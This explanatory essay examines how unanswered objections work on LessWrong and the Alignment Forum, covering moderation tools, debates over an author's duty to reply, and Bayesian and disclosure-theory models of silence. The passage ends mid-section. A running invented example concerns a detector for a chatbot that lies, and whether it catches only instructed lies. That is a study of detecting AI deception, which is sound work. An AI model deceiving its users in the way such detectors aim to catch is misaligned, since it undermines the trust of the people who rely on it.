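# Unanswered objections on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum

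## What counts as an unanswered objection

LessWrong is a public web forum where people post essays and debate them in the comments. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and writer, founded it in 2009 as a place to discuss human rationality. Most informal writing on AI alignment, the problem of making powerful AI systems act in line with human values, now appears there. In 2018 the LessWrong team launched the AI Alignment Forum, a smaller site for alignment researchers. Much of the work on these two sites never goes to a journal, so readers' objections are the main public check on it. Authors answer some objections, but others go unanswered, sometimes for years, and later readers have to decide what the lack of a reply means.

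### Two sites, one set of posts

LessWrong and the Alignment Forum share a database. According to the AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!* from August 2021, every post or comment made on the Alignment Forum also appears on LessWrong automatically. A LessWrong post or comment appears on the Alignment Forum only after a forum member or an administrator promotes it.

Anyone can open a LessWrong account and comment, but moderators read each newcomer's first post and first comment before it goes live, according to the site's guide for new users. On the Alignment Forum, only members can post and comment directly, and there were between 50 and 100 of them in 2021. Everyone else can submit something, which appears on LessWrong while they wait up to three days for a decision.

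One post can therefore have two pages with different comments. If a non-member objects to the post, the objection appears on the LessWrong page but not on the Alignment Forum page unless somebody promotes it. Someone who reads only the Alignment Forum may see no objections.

Researchers wanted this filter. In a discussion of the 2021 post *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards*, one of the forum's organizers explained that almost everyone the team consulted while setting it up said they would not take part in an open forum. The researcher who wrote that post had also written a long survey of interpretability papers with Owen Shen. The survey appeared on the Alignment Forum, but the researcher could not respond to comments there without membership. The August 2021 FAQ does promise that people whose posts are promoted can respond. An author's silence on the Alignment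 Forum has therefore sometimes had a purely technical cause.

### Comments in place of referees

At a journal, an editor sends a manuscript to referees, passes their objections to the author, and can refuse to publish the paper until the author revises it or explains why an objection fails. Because the author wants the paper published, they have a reason to respond.

On the forums, publication comes before review, which is one reason the founders of the AI Alignment Forum chose the format. They listed immediate publication and "distributed rating of quality", which they equated with peer review, as advantages over journals and conferences. The rating is karma, the score that readers' votes give to a post or comment. Votes don't include reasons, so the rest of a referee's job, working out what is wrong with an argument and telling the author, is left to whoever comments.

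Oliver Habryka, LessWrong's head administrator, announced a ban on a prolific critic in *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)* (2025). In that post, he reports that people often describe the site as one that "really forces you to get your arguments together". Zack M. Davis, a frequent LessWrong author who opposed the ban, argues in *Comment on "Banning Said Achmiz"* (2026) that a web forum can force anyone to do that only through commenters who point out where a post is wrong.

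"Forces" is too strong, though, if it means that somebody can make the author reply. In its FAQ, LessWrong lists what its moderators do. They sort new posts, delete spam, warn users, lock threads, restrict how often someone may comment, and ban people. Nothing on the list lets them require an answer from an author or hold a post back until one arrives. The nearest thing to an editor's acceptance is curation, in which the team picks about three posts a week and emails them to a list that had over 30,000 subscribers in January 2025. The FAQ's criteria for curation are that a post be well written, insightful, instructive or otherwise important; whether its author has dealt with the objections to it is not among them. The one person to whom the Alignment Forum does promise an explanation, of at least one sentence, is someone whose submission it has rejected. A critic gets no such promise. (Whether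 authors have a duty to answer anyway is a matter of long dispute among users.)

In 2016 Anna Salamon, a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, described what a forum might achieve without an editor. She wanted a single shared conversation in which people could point out apparent errors and have this "actually taken into account or else replied-to". If enough people upvoted a piece of writing, others would reliably read it, respond to it, and point out when later posts ignored its evidence. Davis, who quotes the passage, adds that when Habryka laid out his plans for the rebuilt site in September 2017, he cited Salamon's post as very important to him.

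Salamon was describing something she thought the community lacked at the time, so her words are poor evidence of how the forum works. Her standard is also less strict than it may seem. Attention depends on upvotes, so nobody is expected to respond to an objection that few people notice, and the "or else" allows an author to correct a mistake without replying to the person who found it.

### Which objections matter

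A substantive objection is a criticism that, if correct, would defeat or seriously weaken a main claim of the post. A reader can recognize one by working out what the post's conclusion depends on, without deciding whether the objection is correct.

In an invented example, Ruth publishes a post arguing that a simple detector can tell when a chatbot is lying. She instructed a model to lie in half of a set of conversations and to be honest in the rest, then trained the detector on the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. The detector was right 95% of the time on conversations she had kept out of training. She concludes that developers could use it to screen new models for deception. Karl comments that the model lied only when instructed to, so the detector may have learned to recognize the instruction. If so, it wouldn't help with a model that lies unprompted,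 which is the kind developers would be screening for. He also mentions that one of her charts has a mislabeled axis.

Karl's worry about the instruction is substantive. If he is right, Ruth's recommendation is unsupported, even though the 95% figure is accurate. The axis label is a side point. LessWrong users call a part of an argument "load-bearing" if the conclusion depends on it. The site also lets users attach reactions to a comment, including "Nitpick" and "Not a crux", the second of which means that changing one's mind on the point would not change one's other beliefs. Habryka describes authors who find the site unrewarding because commenters tear apart things that are not load-bearing. Davis thinks such errors are still worth pointing out, since they could mislead somebody. He is right about the axis, and Ruth should fix it, but her claim about detectors does not depend on it.

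Ruth may disagree with Karl about what her main claim is. Suppose she clicks "Not a crux" and says she only meant to report an accuracy figure. The answer then depends on what she wrote in the post. If she ended it by recommending the detector for screening, Karl has objected to a main claim, even if she now disagrees.

Questions are also hard to classify, because many objections are phrased as questions. Habryka gives an example from mathematics seminars, where someone who politely asks how the speaker got from a lemma to a proof may be confused or may have spotted a hole. One can treat a question like any other objection by supposing that it has no good answer and asking how that would affect the conclusion. If Karl had written only "Did the model ever lie without an instruction?", his question would qualify as an objection.

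### What can happen to an objection

An unanswered objection is a substantive objection whose merits the author has not publicly addressed. People use "unanswered" more loosely, for at least seven different outcomes.

Ruth may simply never reply. Karl's comment stays there, perhaps with a good deal of karma, and nothing from her appears beneath it.

Ruth may instead write that she has a deadline and won't be continuing. Karl then knows what she intends to do, but nobody has learned anything about the detector, so she has explained her silence without answering his objection. The forums have customs for this. Users speak of "tapping out", which the AI Alignment Forum defines as leaving a discussion without accepting defeat or claiming victory, and they can also use a "Bowing Out" reaction. An earlier trial set of reactions included "Not planning to respond", which one commenter on *Reacts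 now enabled on 100% of posts* found passive-aggressive. Other reactions come closer to an answer. With "Weak Argument", Ruth gives her verdict without her reasons. With "Already addressed", she makes a claim that anyone can check. If her post did include a test on unprompted lies, she answered Karl's objection before he wrote it.

She might instead thank Karl, correct the axis label and not address the rest of his comment. A reply only to a side point is the easiest outcome to misread, because the discussion looks productive and anyone counting replies to critical comments would record his as answered.

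An objection can also go unanswered partway through a discussion. Suppose Ruth replies to Karl that she worded the instruction in fifty different ways, so the detector could not have been responding to a particular phrase. Karl responds that all fifty wordings have the same meaning, and that the detector could have picked up on the meaning. Ruth does not reply again. Her reply addressed the merits of his first objection, so it no longer counts as unanswered, but his second one does. If Karl had instead stopped replying after Ruth mentioned the fifty wordings, it would be rash to conclude that she had persuaded him. As Habryka notes, critics can leave a thread at any point and nobody holds it against them. Karl may also have been unable to reply, because the site automatically restricts how often heavily downvoted users can comment.

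Another user, Lena, might answer for Ruth by rerunning the experiment on unprompted lies and finding that the detector still catches most of them. For a reader who wants to know whether the detector works, this is more useful than any comment from Ruth. But it doesn't show whether Ruth would defend her post the same way. If Ruth endorses Lena's result, in a sentence or with the "Agreed" reaction, it counts as her answer too. Until then, someone else has answered the objection but the author has not.

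Ruth may also have answered Karl somewhere other than under his comment. If she did so in a later post or another thread, her answer is public but not linked from his comment. She could also revise the post, which is a respectable way to deal with criticism. *You don't have to respond to every comment* (2022), a post on the related Effective Altruism Forum, recommends working feedback into one's posts and rejects any obligation to reply. If Ruth adds a note to the revised text that credits Karl and explains the change, that note is a public reply. If she makes the change silently, she meets Salamon's standard, but the sentence Karl objected to is no longer in the post for readers to see.

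If Ruth convinces Karl by email, his objection still counts as unanswered under the definition, even though Karl is content, because other readers cannot examine what convinced him. Private correspondence can also change a post without readers knowing. Davis recalls being disappointed when commenters did not take the conclusion of one of his posts as he had meant it. He emailed a proposed rewrite to Said Achmiz, the critic whom Habryka later banned. Achmiz still found it confusing and kept pressing, particularly on an analogy Davis was fond of, until Davis cut the analogy. Readers of the revised passage could not tell that this exchange had taken place.

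Finally, Ruth may return after three years and concede that the detector had learned to spot the instruction. This fully answers the objection, but too late to help people who relied on the post in the meantime, and few of them are likely to see it because attention to old posts fades. Any claim that an objection is unanswered therefore needs a date.

### What the page does not show

Objections, like emails, can be missing from a public thread. In 2018 Habryka announced, in *[Meta] New moderation tools and moderation guidelines*, that authors with enough karma could delete comments on their own posts, remove whole threads without a trace, and ban individual users from commenting. According to LessWrong's FAQ, authors now need 50 karma to moderate a personal blog post and 2,000 to moderate one on the front page. The critic receives the text of a deleted comment in a private message, but if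 the author chose to leave no trace, other readers can't see that anything was removed.

LessWrong keeps a public moderation log, an idea a commenter raised in reply to the 2018 announcement. Readers have to think to look there, and the log has had gaps. A user later found only ten deleted comments in it and noticed that some bans from years earlier were missing. A moderator explained that the buttons for loading older entries had been lost in a redesign and promised to restore them.

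Bans are harder to account for because they prevent objections from being written. In the same discussion, a moderator argued that a banned critic can still write a top-level post, which has a better chance of correcting the record than a comment deep in a thread. One user replied that bans still discourage criticism, make the remaining criticism harder to find, and make it harder to tell that an author is ignoring critics. A reader who looks only at Ruth's page will miss both a banned critic's post and a newcomer's rejected comment, which appears without a username on a separate page of rejected content.

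Authors look less responsive than they are when they answer objections privately or elsewhere. Deletions, bans and rejections also hide some objections, so a post looks less disputed than it is. Readers can't tell from the page which effect is larger.

The page also doesn't show whether Ruth read Karl's comment. She can turn off reply notifications in her account settings, and if she upvoted the comment, her vote is anonymous. Authors can click a reaction called "I Saw This", but one who doesn't may still have read the comment. People who intend to answer comments sometimes miss them, even on LessWrong's own help pages. Under the LessWrong FAQ, one user asked whether the old copyright rules still applied, and another asked whether he could archive the site for private use. The eventual reply began by expressing regret that the comment had been missed.

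## Do authors owe their critics an answer?

Since the site's first year, LessWrong users have argued about authors who read an objection and choose not to answer it. In 2009 Wei Dai, a programmer known for an early design for digital money, posted a satire called "Agree, Retort, or Ignore?" Its narrator is a student living a few generations from now whose friend Sasha studies software archaeology. Sasha reports that people in the early twenty-first century could publicly ignore an argument against their position without consequences. The narrator assumes she is joking and wonders why the injured party didn't go to arbitration, have the offender shunned, or, failing that, challenge them to a duel to the death.

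The demand behind the joke is modest, since an author in Dai's future may leave an objection unanswered as long as they say so. Sasha mentions one person declaring that further debate would be unproductive as a respectable way to end a discussion. The narrator is shocked that people just stopped, without indicating where the disagreement stood.

Dai had already seriously proposed such a norm, with little effect. Under it, anyone who received a contrary argument would either reply or mark the status of the disagreement, with common-sense exceptions. He thought marking it would take a couple of mouse clicks, and he offered to program the feature himself.

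### Why commenters resisted

One commenter found the norm too vague to apply. Nobody can demand a reply to every reply, so the site would need an easily checked standard for who must answer what. Dai responded that his norm was clearer than familiar ones such as "don't flame or troll". That is a little generous, because a moderator can enforce a rule against trolling by reading a comment and judging it, whereas enforcing Dai's norm means judging whether a missing comment ought to exist, after first deciding whether the objection was any good.

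Clicking may also take more work than it seems. Another user often stopped replying out of a vague sense that a thread wasn't worth more time, and expected that turning this into a stated reason would take real effort. This user preferred a button that would let readers ask for a reason.

A different commenter explained that silence is the safe choice for authors because it is deniable, since the author may have forgotten or gone on vacation. A hasty reply looks disrespectful, and a good one invites a follow-up that needs another good reply. This explains authors' behavior without defending it. If readers think worse of an author for a short, blunt reply than for silence, they are punishing the wrong thing. The commenter wanted readers to accept a bare statement of the author's view as a last word, without holding the missing argument against the author.

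Others objected that blogging is leisure. One person said they would not post at all if posting meant promising future time to answer replies. Someone replied, agreeing that answering shouldn't be a commitment. But they valued seeing an argument end properly, even with "I don't see any value in continuing this debate", so they settled on encouraging it.

If blogging is leisure, nobody can make Ruth spend her weekend answering Karl's comment about her lie detector. But that doesn't mean readers should trust her claim as much as before if she leaves the comment unanswered.

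A reply doesn't guarantee a resolution, either. One of Dai's supporters brought up the long debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson over whether AI or brain simulations would dominate the coming century. They answered each other at length but never gave readers updated probability estimates.

Years later, Dai asked a user who had made a critical remark for at least one example. The user refused on principle, saying that readers had already downvoted an earlier reply written out of courtesy. The user argued that nobody has a right to demand a reply that will predictably harm the person who gives it, and that Dai's 2009 norm would only add one more rule for people to game. The user had drafted an answer but erased it. By the satire's standard, this was a perfectly good way to end the exchange, though it left Dai without the example he had asked for.

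### One last message

In 2020 Elliot Temple, a philosophy writer who posts on LessWrong as curi, drafted a rule with clearer limits for ending a discussion. It applies once two people have each written at least three messages, or perhaps five. Someone who wants to leave explains why in one final message, then reads one reply, which may point out a mistake in that reasoning, and the discussion ends. Temple accepted that anyone may stop talking at any time, but he wanted a bad exit to count against a person's reputation because he thought people often leave when they are losing.

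Several commenters thought Temple had the default backwards. One argued that a discussion needs both sides' agreement to continue, so either can stop without justification. Another, remizidae, would not join any debate with such rigid exit rules, and asked why being busy wasn't an adequate excuse. Temple's draft does allow "I'm busy" as a reason. But an author who is losing can also write "I'm busy", so the rule would catch only those who fail to give a plausible excuse.

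Another commenter doubted that the problem existed. The commenter argued that if people leave to escape arguments, somebody should be able to find users who habitually drop out at awkward moments, but Temple had pointed only to individual threads that stopped. Temple replied that it is hard to prove anything from unexplained exits, which was part of his complaint. The commenter also noticed that Temple hadn't answered remizidae's question.

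A writer at Econlib, an economics site, says that when someone makes "one last point" before leaving a fruitless argument, the other side rushes to make its own last point, and the argument resumes. Temple's rule breaks this cycle because the person leaving only has to read the rebuttal. But this means that every discussion that ends under the rule ends with an unanswered message. If Karl uses his final message to raise a new and better objection to the detector, that objection will go unanswered.

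*my experience with my debate policy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes a harder line, arguing that people who neither give their reasons nor point to where others can read them are conceding the public debate, unless they are still working on an argument they will soon publish. This is right about persuasion, because readers have no reason to change their minds over an argument they can't see. But calling silence a concession treats someone who never agreed to a debate as having lost one.

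### Leaving without a verdict

The commenter who doubted Temple had announced a limit of two more replies, a practice he had recommended before, and Temple agreed that such a warning would be a large improvement on what people usually do. Announcing a limit is a variant of tapping out, which a user called Rain brought to LessWrong. According to *Tapping Out*, the site's entry on the custom by orthonormal, Grognor and Ruby, people may tap out for any reason they find suitable, including that they are getting too emotionally invested. They don't get the last word, but unlike Temple's rule, the custom doesn't require them to explain themselves or read rebuttals.

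*On Tapping Out* takes its phrase from martial arts, which its author has practiced for most of his life. When a pinned student slaps the mat in a training drill, the partner lets go at once, and nobody thinks of it as a loss. The author wants the same online, having watched people go on arguing with someone who was plainly trying to leave. He advises readers to use the exact words "I'm tapping out" themselves but to accept any recognizable attempt from others. But if Bella has clearly refuted each of Adam's points, the author will still remember her refutations after Adam taps out.

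*Leaving Orbit* says that even "tapping out" sounds a little resentful. It prefers "leaving orbit", a phrase from Center for Applied Rationality workshops, because most parting messages imply something unintended, such as that the critic has raised nothing worth answering or that the person leaving has no answer. It also accepts leaving without a message. If the phrase ever became an expectation, it would suggest leaving silently more often, on purpose, to keep the phrase from becoming a rule, which is close to the opposite of what Dai wanted.

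A commenter with experience of jiu-jitsu thought the new phrase would fail. In his sport "a tap is a tap", and nobody has to accept an excuse, even a true one. He argued that calling the exit something else would only hide information that people need in order to learn when to assert less and listen more. Another commenter replied that intellectual argument should be more like two chess grandmasters analyzing an opening together. They may play opposite sides of the board, but they are trying to find out which side stands better, and either can stop when tired without anyone calling it a defeat. He was less sure about a different problem. People want the freedom to leave at any time and some assurance that a discussion won't end abruptly for no good reason, but no norm can fully provide both.

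The chess player's picture is the better guide to how to treat Ruth, but grandmasters who stop early still haven't found out who has the better position. If Ruth taps out, Karl knows he can stop waiting, while a developer deciding whether to use her detector knows no more than before. Tapping out may settle what Ruth owes Karl, but it doesn't settle what she owes people who rely on her post.

### Achmiz and Habryka

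Said Achmiz argues that authors have a duty to answer critics because of what happens to a claim when they don't, and hardly at all because of courtesy to the critic. The dispute began when he asked what "authentic" meant in a post by Vaniver, a longtime user, that relied on the word. Vaniver agreed that the post lacked an explanation and edited it. The argument that followed, in 2020, was about what readers should have thought if Vaniver hadn't responded.

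Oliver Habryka complained that questions like this permanently oblige authors to respond, because readers will otherwise think they are ignorant. Achmiz accepted this and wrote that an author who doesn't respond to a simple request for a definition or an example "should be interpreted as ignorant". He added that people without the time to engage shouldn't post on a discussion forum. Habryka later quoted the exchange in *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)*.

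Achmiz qualified this on the same day, and Zack Davis, in *Comment on "Banning Said Achmiz"*, objects that Habryka left the qualification out. Achmiz did not require a reply under the comment itself. The author could answer in a later post, or somebody else could link to an earlier answer by the author or give one that the author endorsed. He thought authors have this obligation for the same reason they have to give evidence and correct factual errors, which is that people who meet these obligations end up with fewer false beliefs. In 2023 he added that people should feel comfortable downvoting and ignoring any comment, including his, if they don't expect a productive exchange. Davis reconciles the two positions by pointing out that Achmiz regards simple requests for definitions and examples as productive.

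That makes his view more reasonable but much narrower. Someone who builds a post around the word "authentic" can presumably say what it means in a sentence or two, so failing to do so suggests that they don't know. But to answer Karl's objection to the detector properly, Ruth would have to collect lies that the model told without being instructed to and run her experiment again. It would be unreasonable to presume her ignorant because she hadn't done that within a few days. The presumption is strongest for requests that take a minute to satisfy, and many substantive objections take far longer to answer.

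Habryka asked where an obligation to reply was supposed to come from. Yudkowsky had answered only a small fraction of the comments on his posts, and Habryka did not think readers should call him ignorant for that. Achmiz replied that in most cases they shouldn't, because Yudkowsky had dealt with the question in some other way, but that in some cases they absolutely should. Habryka's main argument was that the expectation of a reply was driving away some of the site's best writers. He has since guessed that a satisfactory answer takes about five times as long as the criticism.

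The two sides disagreed less than the length of their argument suggests. Another user in the 2020 thread rejected the presumption of ignorance but offered a softer version, in which readers should trust the post less. Habryka said he thought he agreed, though he expected to disagree about how much less. So the person most opposed to a duty to answer accepted that silence can make a post less trustworthy, but he rejected a penalty for the author.

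Achmiz and Habryka also meant different things by "obligation". Achmiz meant a rule of good reasoning, which holds whether or not anyone enforces it. Habryka meant a social fact, which he thinks individual users can create by behaving as if the obligation exists, since enough readers will go along with it. This view figured in the August 2025 ban. Habryka wrote in the announcement that the site was close to a consensus that authors need not answer each of Achmiz's questions, but that most authors had never seen anybody say so, and that every new question from Achmiz implied the opposite. The moderators had asked Achmiz to stop implying it, and he denied that he was implying it.

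In his May 2026 reply, Davis finds it odd to say that authors can't ignore Achmiz because Achmiz thinks they shouldn't, when Habryka himself disagrees with Achmiz about this. Davis thinks people should be able to tolerate a critic thinking less of them. He is right that having an opinion about authors is different from demanding something of them. He responds less well to Habryka's worry that onlookers may share the opinion without having thought about it.

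One commenter on the ban suggested a simpler remedy, a written site policy that authors are not expected to respond to comments. Achmiz could still think an author ignorant, but anyone could link to the policy when he tried to persuade others. Habryka had doubted in his announcement that adding a clarification to the new-user guidelines would change much. A policy like this would protect authors from the charge of rudeness, but any unsupported claims they made would still lack support.

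### An obligation of the argument

Philosophers who study argument have debated a similar duty. In *Manifest Rationality* (2000), Ralph Johnson divides an argument into an "illative core", which consists of the premises and the conclusion they support, and a "dialectical tier", in which the arguer addresses objections and rival positions. Johnson thinks an argument without the second part is incomplete, because the purpose of arguing is to persuade people rationally, and rational people who know of a serious objection will want to hear the arguer's response.

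On this account, Ruth's duty may begin before Karl writes anything. If researchers already know that lie detectors of this kind can pick up on the instruction to lie, she should have addressed this possibility in her post. After Karl's comment, she can no longer say she hadn't thought of it. She can still fulfill her duty without talking to Karl, by adding a paragraph to the post. Johnson's requirement therefore resembles Achmiz's qualified one. It also fits Salamon's wish that people take an error into account "or else" reply to whoever pointed it out.

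In *The Philosophy of Argument* (1999), the Canadian philosopher Trudy Govier pointed out a problem with requiring every argument to have a dialectical tier, in which the arguer answers objections. Those answers are usually arguments too, so they would need dialectical tiers of their own, and so on, and nobody could ever finish making a case.

This started when Ruth brought up her fifty wordings and Karl objected that they all mean the same thing. If she now trains the detector on lies in one language and tests it on another, Karl can object that the model may represent the instruction the same way in both.

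Johnson's account suggests limiting the duty to known objections. This helps at first, because it excludes any objection nobody has thought of. But each answer Ruth publishes gives Karl something new to object to, and she knows about his objection once he posts it. She could also answer only objections that would refute her main claim if they were right. She could then ignore the mislabeled axis, but she would still have to answer Karl's point about the fifty wordings, which is as damaging as his first objection.

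Even a finite regress can wear people out on a forum. *Against Interminable Arguments* (2016), a post on the blog Slate Star Codex, warns that communities which value seeking out counterarguments can come to treat reviving endless disputes as a virtue and staying out of them as cowardice.

The regress rules out an all-or-nothing duty, under which an argument is worthless until its author has answered every objection, but it doesn't rule out a duty that comes in degrees. Answering Karl's first objection makes Ruth's case better, and answering his second would make it better still. She may stop whenever she likes, and her readers can then trust the detector as much as her case so far justifies.

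### A weaker norm

A similar disagreement took place on the Effective Altruism Forum in June 2022. The author of *You don't have to respond to every comment* is Lizka, whose job involved engaging with that forum. She opposes even a strong norm of replying. Under such a norm, she argues, some people would spend too much time and energy on replies, and others would never post because they couldn't face the comments. For anyone who feels awkward saying nothing, she supplies a stock response that thanks the commenter and declines to engage further. (Duncan Sabien, a frequent LessWrong author, calls this kind of permission a little naïve in *Obligated to Respond*, because of the audience.)

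A commenter who calls himself Owen agreed with Lizka's post as written but worried about its effect. He wanted a norm that people try to respond to substantive comments, but can fail to when it is inconvenient. He compared an author to someone giving a talk, who may have good reason not to take questions but should make some room for them if possible. If the forum fully endorsed silence, he thought, readers who saw an unanswered pointed question under one of his posts might assume he was busy and had a good response. If he had none, the question would never get the attention it deserved unless somebody turned it into a separate post.

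Someone replied that authors may have to choose between answering comments and writing their next post. The philosopher William MacAskill, for instance, had said that the comments made him uncomfortable posting there, and had announced under his latest post that he would not respond to any. Owen accepted that not responding is sometimes right, but he would generally prefer people to write half as many posts and engage properly with the comments.

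He thought the right norm would hurt a little on both sides, with some comments going unanswered and some authors feeling pressed to reply. He suspected that the pressure on the forum was already about right on average but badly distributed, since some people found the obligation overwhelming and others didn't feel it at all. This is the hardest problem for his proposal, because a general appeal to answer more comments will mostly reach authors who already worry about them, while those who never reply can ignore it.

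Owen's best suggestion is that a short reply, such as "good point" or "I want to think more about that", would often be enough. Neither takes as much time as a full duty to reply would demand, but they aren't equally useful to readers. If Ruth says she wants to think more, she explains her silence but doesn't answer the objection. If she writes "Good point, I only tested lies I had asked for, so don't use this for screening yet", she has answered Karl in one sentence. Habryka's fivefold estimate is for a reply that readers will accept as satisfactory, which usually means a defense. An author who can see a gap can admit it much more quickly.

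## What a reader can infer from an author's silence

A developer deciding whether to use Ruth's lie detector has to judge Karl's objection whether or not Ruth owed him a reply. The best first step is to check the objection against her post. Her silence is also evidence, but it may be strong or very weak.

A reader may infer something from Ruth's silence, though it is hard to work out how much. Logic textbooks often list arguments from missing evidence as a fallacy, the "argument from ignorance", but Oaksford and Hahn (2004) conclude in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance* that the textbook examples are weak rather than fallacious. Eva and Hartmann (2017) argue in *When No Reason For Is A Reason Against* that, under certain conditions, having no argument for a claim is itself a good argument against it.

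### Two authors who don't reply

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, is easiest to use here with odds. If a reader thinks there is a 40% chance that an objection is sound, meaning that it is correct, the odds are 40 to 60, or about 0.67. When the author stays silent, the reader multiplies those odds by a likelihood ratio:

> odds after silence = odds before silence × P(silence if the objection is sound) / P(silence if it is unsound)

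If an author is equally likely to ignore sound and unsound objections, the ratio is 1 and silence changes nothing.

Suppose Ruth rarely answers comments. She replies to 30% of unsound objections and 15% of sound ones, which she finds harder to answer. She ignores 70% of unsound objections and 85% of sound ones, so she is about 1.2 times as likely (0.85/0.70) to ignore a sound objection as an unsound one. Her silence raises the reader's odds that an objection is sound from 0.67 to 0.81, or from a probability of 40% to about 45%.

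Karl has also criticized a post by Ines, who answers nearly everybody. She replies to 90% of unsound objections but only 30% of sound ones, so she is seven times as likely to ignore a sound objection (70%) as an unsound one (10%). A reader who gave Karl a 40% chance of being right should raise that to about 82% after she doesn't reply.

The same results are easier to see as counts. Suppose each author receives 100 objections, of which 40 are sound.

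| | Ruth | Ines |
|---|---|---|
| Sound objections ignored, out of 40 | 34 | 28 |
| Unsound objections ignored, out of 60 | 42 | 6 |
| Chance that an ignored objection is sound | 45% | 82% |
| Chance that an answered objection is sound | 25% | 18% |

A reader can learn much from an author's silence only when the author usually replies. Ines's silence is informative because she would almost certainly have answered a bad objection. Ruth ignores 70% of bad objections, so even if she never answered a sound one, her silence would be only about 1.4 times (1/0.70) as likely after a sound objection as after a bad one. The reader would then put the chance that the objection is sound at just below 49%.

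Even if Ines replies often, her silence suggests that an objection is sound only if she answers sound objections less often than unsound ones. If she also answered 90% of sound objections, the ratio would be 1. Authors may not avoid sound objections. In the medical journal *BMJ*, for example, the criticisms that authors answered were on average as severe as those they ignored. Some authors may prefer to answer sound objections because they are more interesting. If an author answers 60% of sound objections and 30% of unsound ones, silence should lower the reader's estimate that an objection is sound from 40% to 28%.

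The starting estimate matters too. A reader who gave Karl's objection a 10% chance of being sound would move to 44% after Ines's silence, and should still think Karl is more likely wrong than right. A short silence is also weak evidence. If a tenth of Ines's replies arrive on the first day, one day of silence should raise a 40% estimate by less than two points.

Readers have to guess all these rates for a real author. The most important is how often the author answers bad objections, which is easy to overlook when considering a good one.

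### When silence is bad news

In one economic theory, silence is as damaging as the worst thing a person could have said. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version in 1981. The theory applies when speaking takes no money or effort, listeners can check any statement, and everybody knows the speaker has the relevant information.

Suppose every used car for sale has an inspection certificate that grades it from 1 to 5. The grades are equally common, and a car is worth 1,000 dollars per grade. Sellers can hide their certificates but can't forge them. If they all hid them, buyers would offer the average value, 3,000 dollars. Owners of grade 5 cars can get more by showing theirs. Once they do, the remaining cars are worth 2,500 dollars on average, so owners of grade 4 cars show their certificates too. The average then falls to 2,000 dollars, so owners of grade 3 cars show theirs,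 and then to 1,500, so owners of grade 2 cars do the same. In the end only owners of grade 1 cars hide their certificates, and buyers are right to assume that a car with a hidden certificate has the lowest grade.

If forum authors were in this position, Ruth's silence would strongly suggest that she had no answer. Authors with strong answers would post them. Authors with fairly good answers would then post theirs, so that readers didn't assume they had worse ones, and this would continue until only authors with no answer stayed silent.

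But replying takes time, so suppose that showing a certificate costs a seller 1,200 dollars. The owner of a grade 5 car still gains by showing it, keeping 3,800 dollars instead of 3,000. So does the owner of a grade 4 car, who keeps 2,800 dollars instead of 2,500. The owner of a grade 3 car would keep 1,800 dollars by showing it but can get 2,000 by saying nothing. The process stops there, so a seller who hides a certificate may have a decent car.

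Habryka guesses that a satisfactory reply takes five times as long to write as the criticism, which suggests that replying takes considerable time. An author may also gain little from it. If Ruth no longer cares what readers of an old thread think about her detector, a reply may not be worth even ten minutes of her time, however good her answer is.

The theory also fails if buyers can't tell whether a seller has a certificate. Suppose showing one is free again, but half the sellers have never had an inspection. Buyers can't penalize every seller who doesn't show a certificate, because many don't have one. They will offer about 2,570 dollars for any car shown without a certificate, so inspected owners of grade 1 and grade 2 cars can withhold their certificates and get the same offer as uninspected sellers.

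On a forum, the corresponding doubt is whether the author saw the objection. Suppose there is only a 50% chance that Ines read Karl's comment. She would then leave 85% of sound objections and 55% of unsound ones unanswered, counting those she never saw. The ratio drops from 7 to about 1.5, and a reader who started at 40% should move only to 51%. A commenter on Dai's proposal said that silence is safe for authors because it is deniable, and in this example, doubt about whether Ines saw the comment makes her silence much weaker evidence that Karl's objection is sound.

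### Readers in the laboratory

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the theory under conditions that favored it. One participant, the sender, privately learned a number from 1 to 5 and could show it to another participant, the receiver, or stay silent, but could not lie. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when the guess was high.

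Senders disclosed favorable numbers and withheld unfavorable ones, so the process described by Grossman and Milgrom began but did not finish. Many receivers were not skeptical enough when a sender stayed silent, at least until they had repeated feedback about their guesses. Senders tended to stay silent when they expected receivers to be too trusting, and their expectations of how receivers would act were accurate on average.

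Forum readers rarely get such feedback. If nobody ever finds out whether Karl was right, a reader who trusted Ruth too much will never learn of the mistake. But we can't yet conclude that forum readers are also too trusting, because the senders could speak without effort or expense, and the receivers knew that every sender had seen the number. If either condition is missing, readers should be less suspicious of silence than those receivers should have been.

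In a different experiment, described in *The Epistemic Weight of Silence*, Young, Madsen and Yousefi (2023) tested whether people adjust for circumstances like these. They propose that silence often comes from a conflict between what people want others to believe and what they can honestly say. A politician who wants to say that a policy worked, but believes that it failed, may say nothing to avoid lying. An observer can infer this belief from the silence, and the inference should be stronger when the politician is well informed and lying carries a heavy penalty.

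In the first study, 325 British participants read eight short dialogues in which a politician ignored a question about tax reforms. The politician was either the finance minister or a very junior member of parliament, and heard the question either in Parliament, where lying was illegal, or in the street from a journalist. The researchers also varied whether the politician would want to answer yes or no. Participants drew stronger conclusions from the minister's silence than from the junior member's, and from silence in Parliament than in the street. A model built on the starting beliefs of a separate group of 49 people accounted for 98% of the variation in the average answers across the eight dialogues.

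The second study's results didn't fit the model as well. Participants judged whether an employee called Carl had misbehaved after a colleague, Keith, refused to comment. When Keith was Carl's enemy, the model predicted that his silence would count most in Carl's favor if the two worked together every day and the question came up at an official inquiry. Instead, participants moved further in Carl's favor when Keith barely knew him or the question came up at a party. Young and colleagues suspect that participants thought Keith was keeping quiet out of loyalty to a fellow worker, but had not found a version of their model that reproduced the result.

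Their model also leaves out the effort of replying. In the model, politicians who believe what they would like to say always say it. The finance minister can do that with one word, but Ruth might have to collect new data to answer Karl. She also may not know whether Karl is right. If she doesn't, readers can infer little about the objection from her silence. Her ignorance would still matter to the developer, because she recommended the detector without knowing whether it would work on unprompted lies.

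### Noticed, recorded and survived

Historians have long argued about whether an event happened if no source mentions it. In 2014 the philosopher Timothy McGrew proposed a test for such arguments from silence, which Milstead sets out with numbers in *Religion and Arguments from Silence*. If the event happened, multiplying three probabilities gives a rough estimate of the chance that historians would have a writer's record of it: that the writer noticed the event, that a writer who noticed it would record it, and that the record survived and historians know of it.

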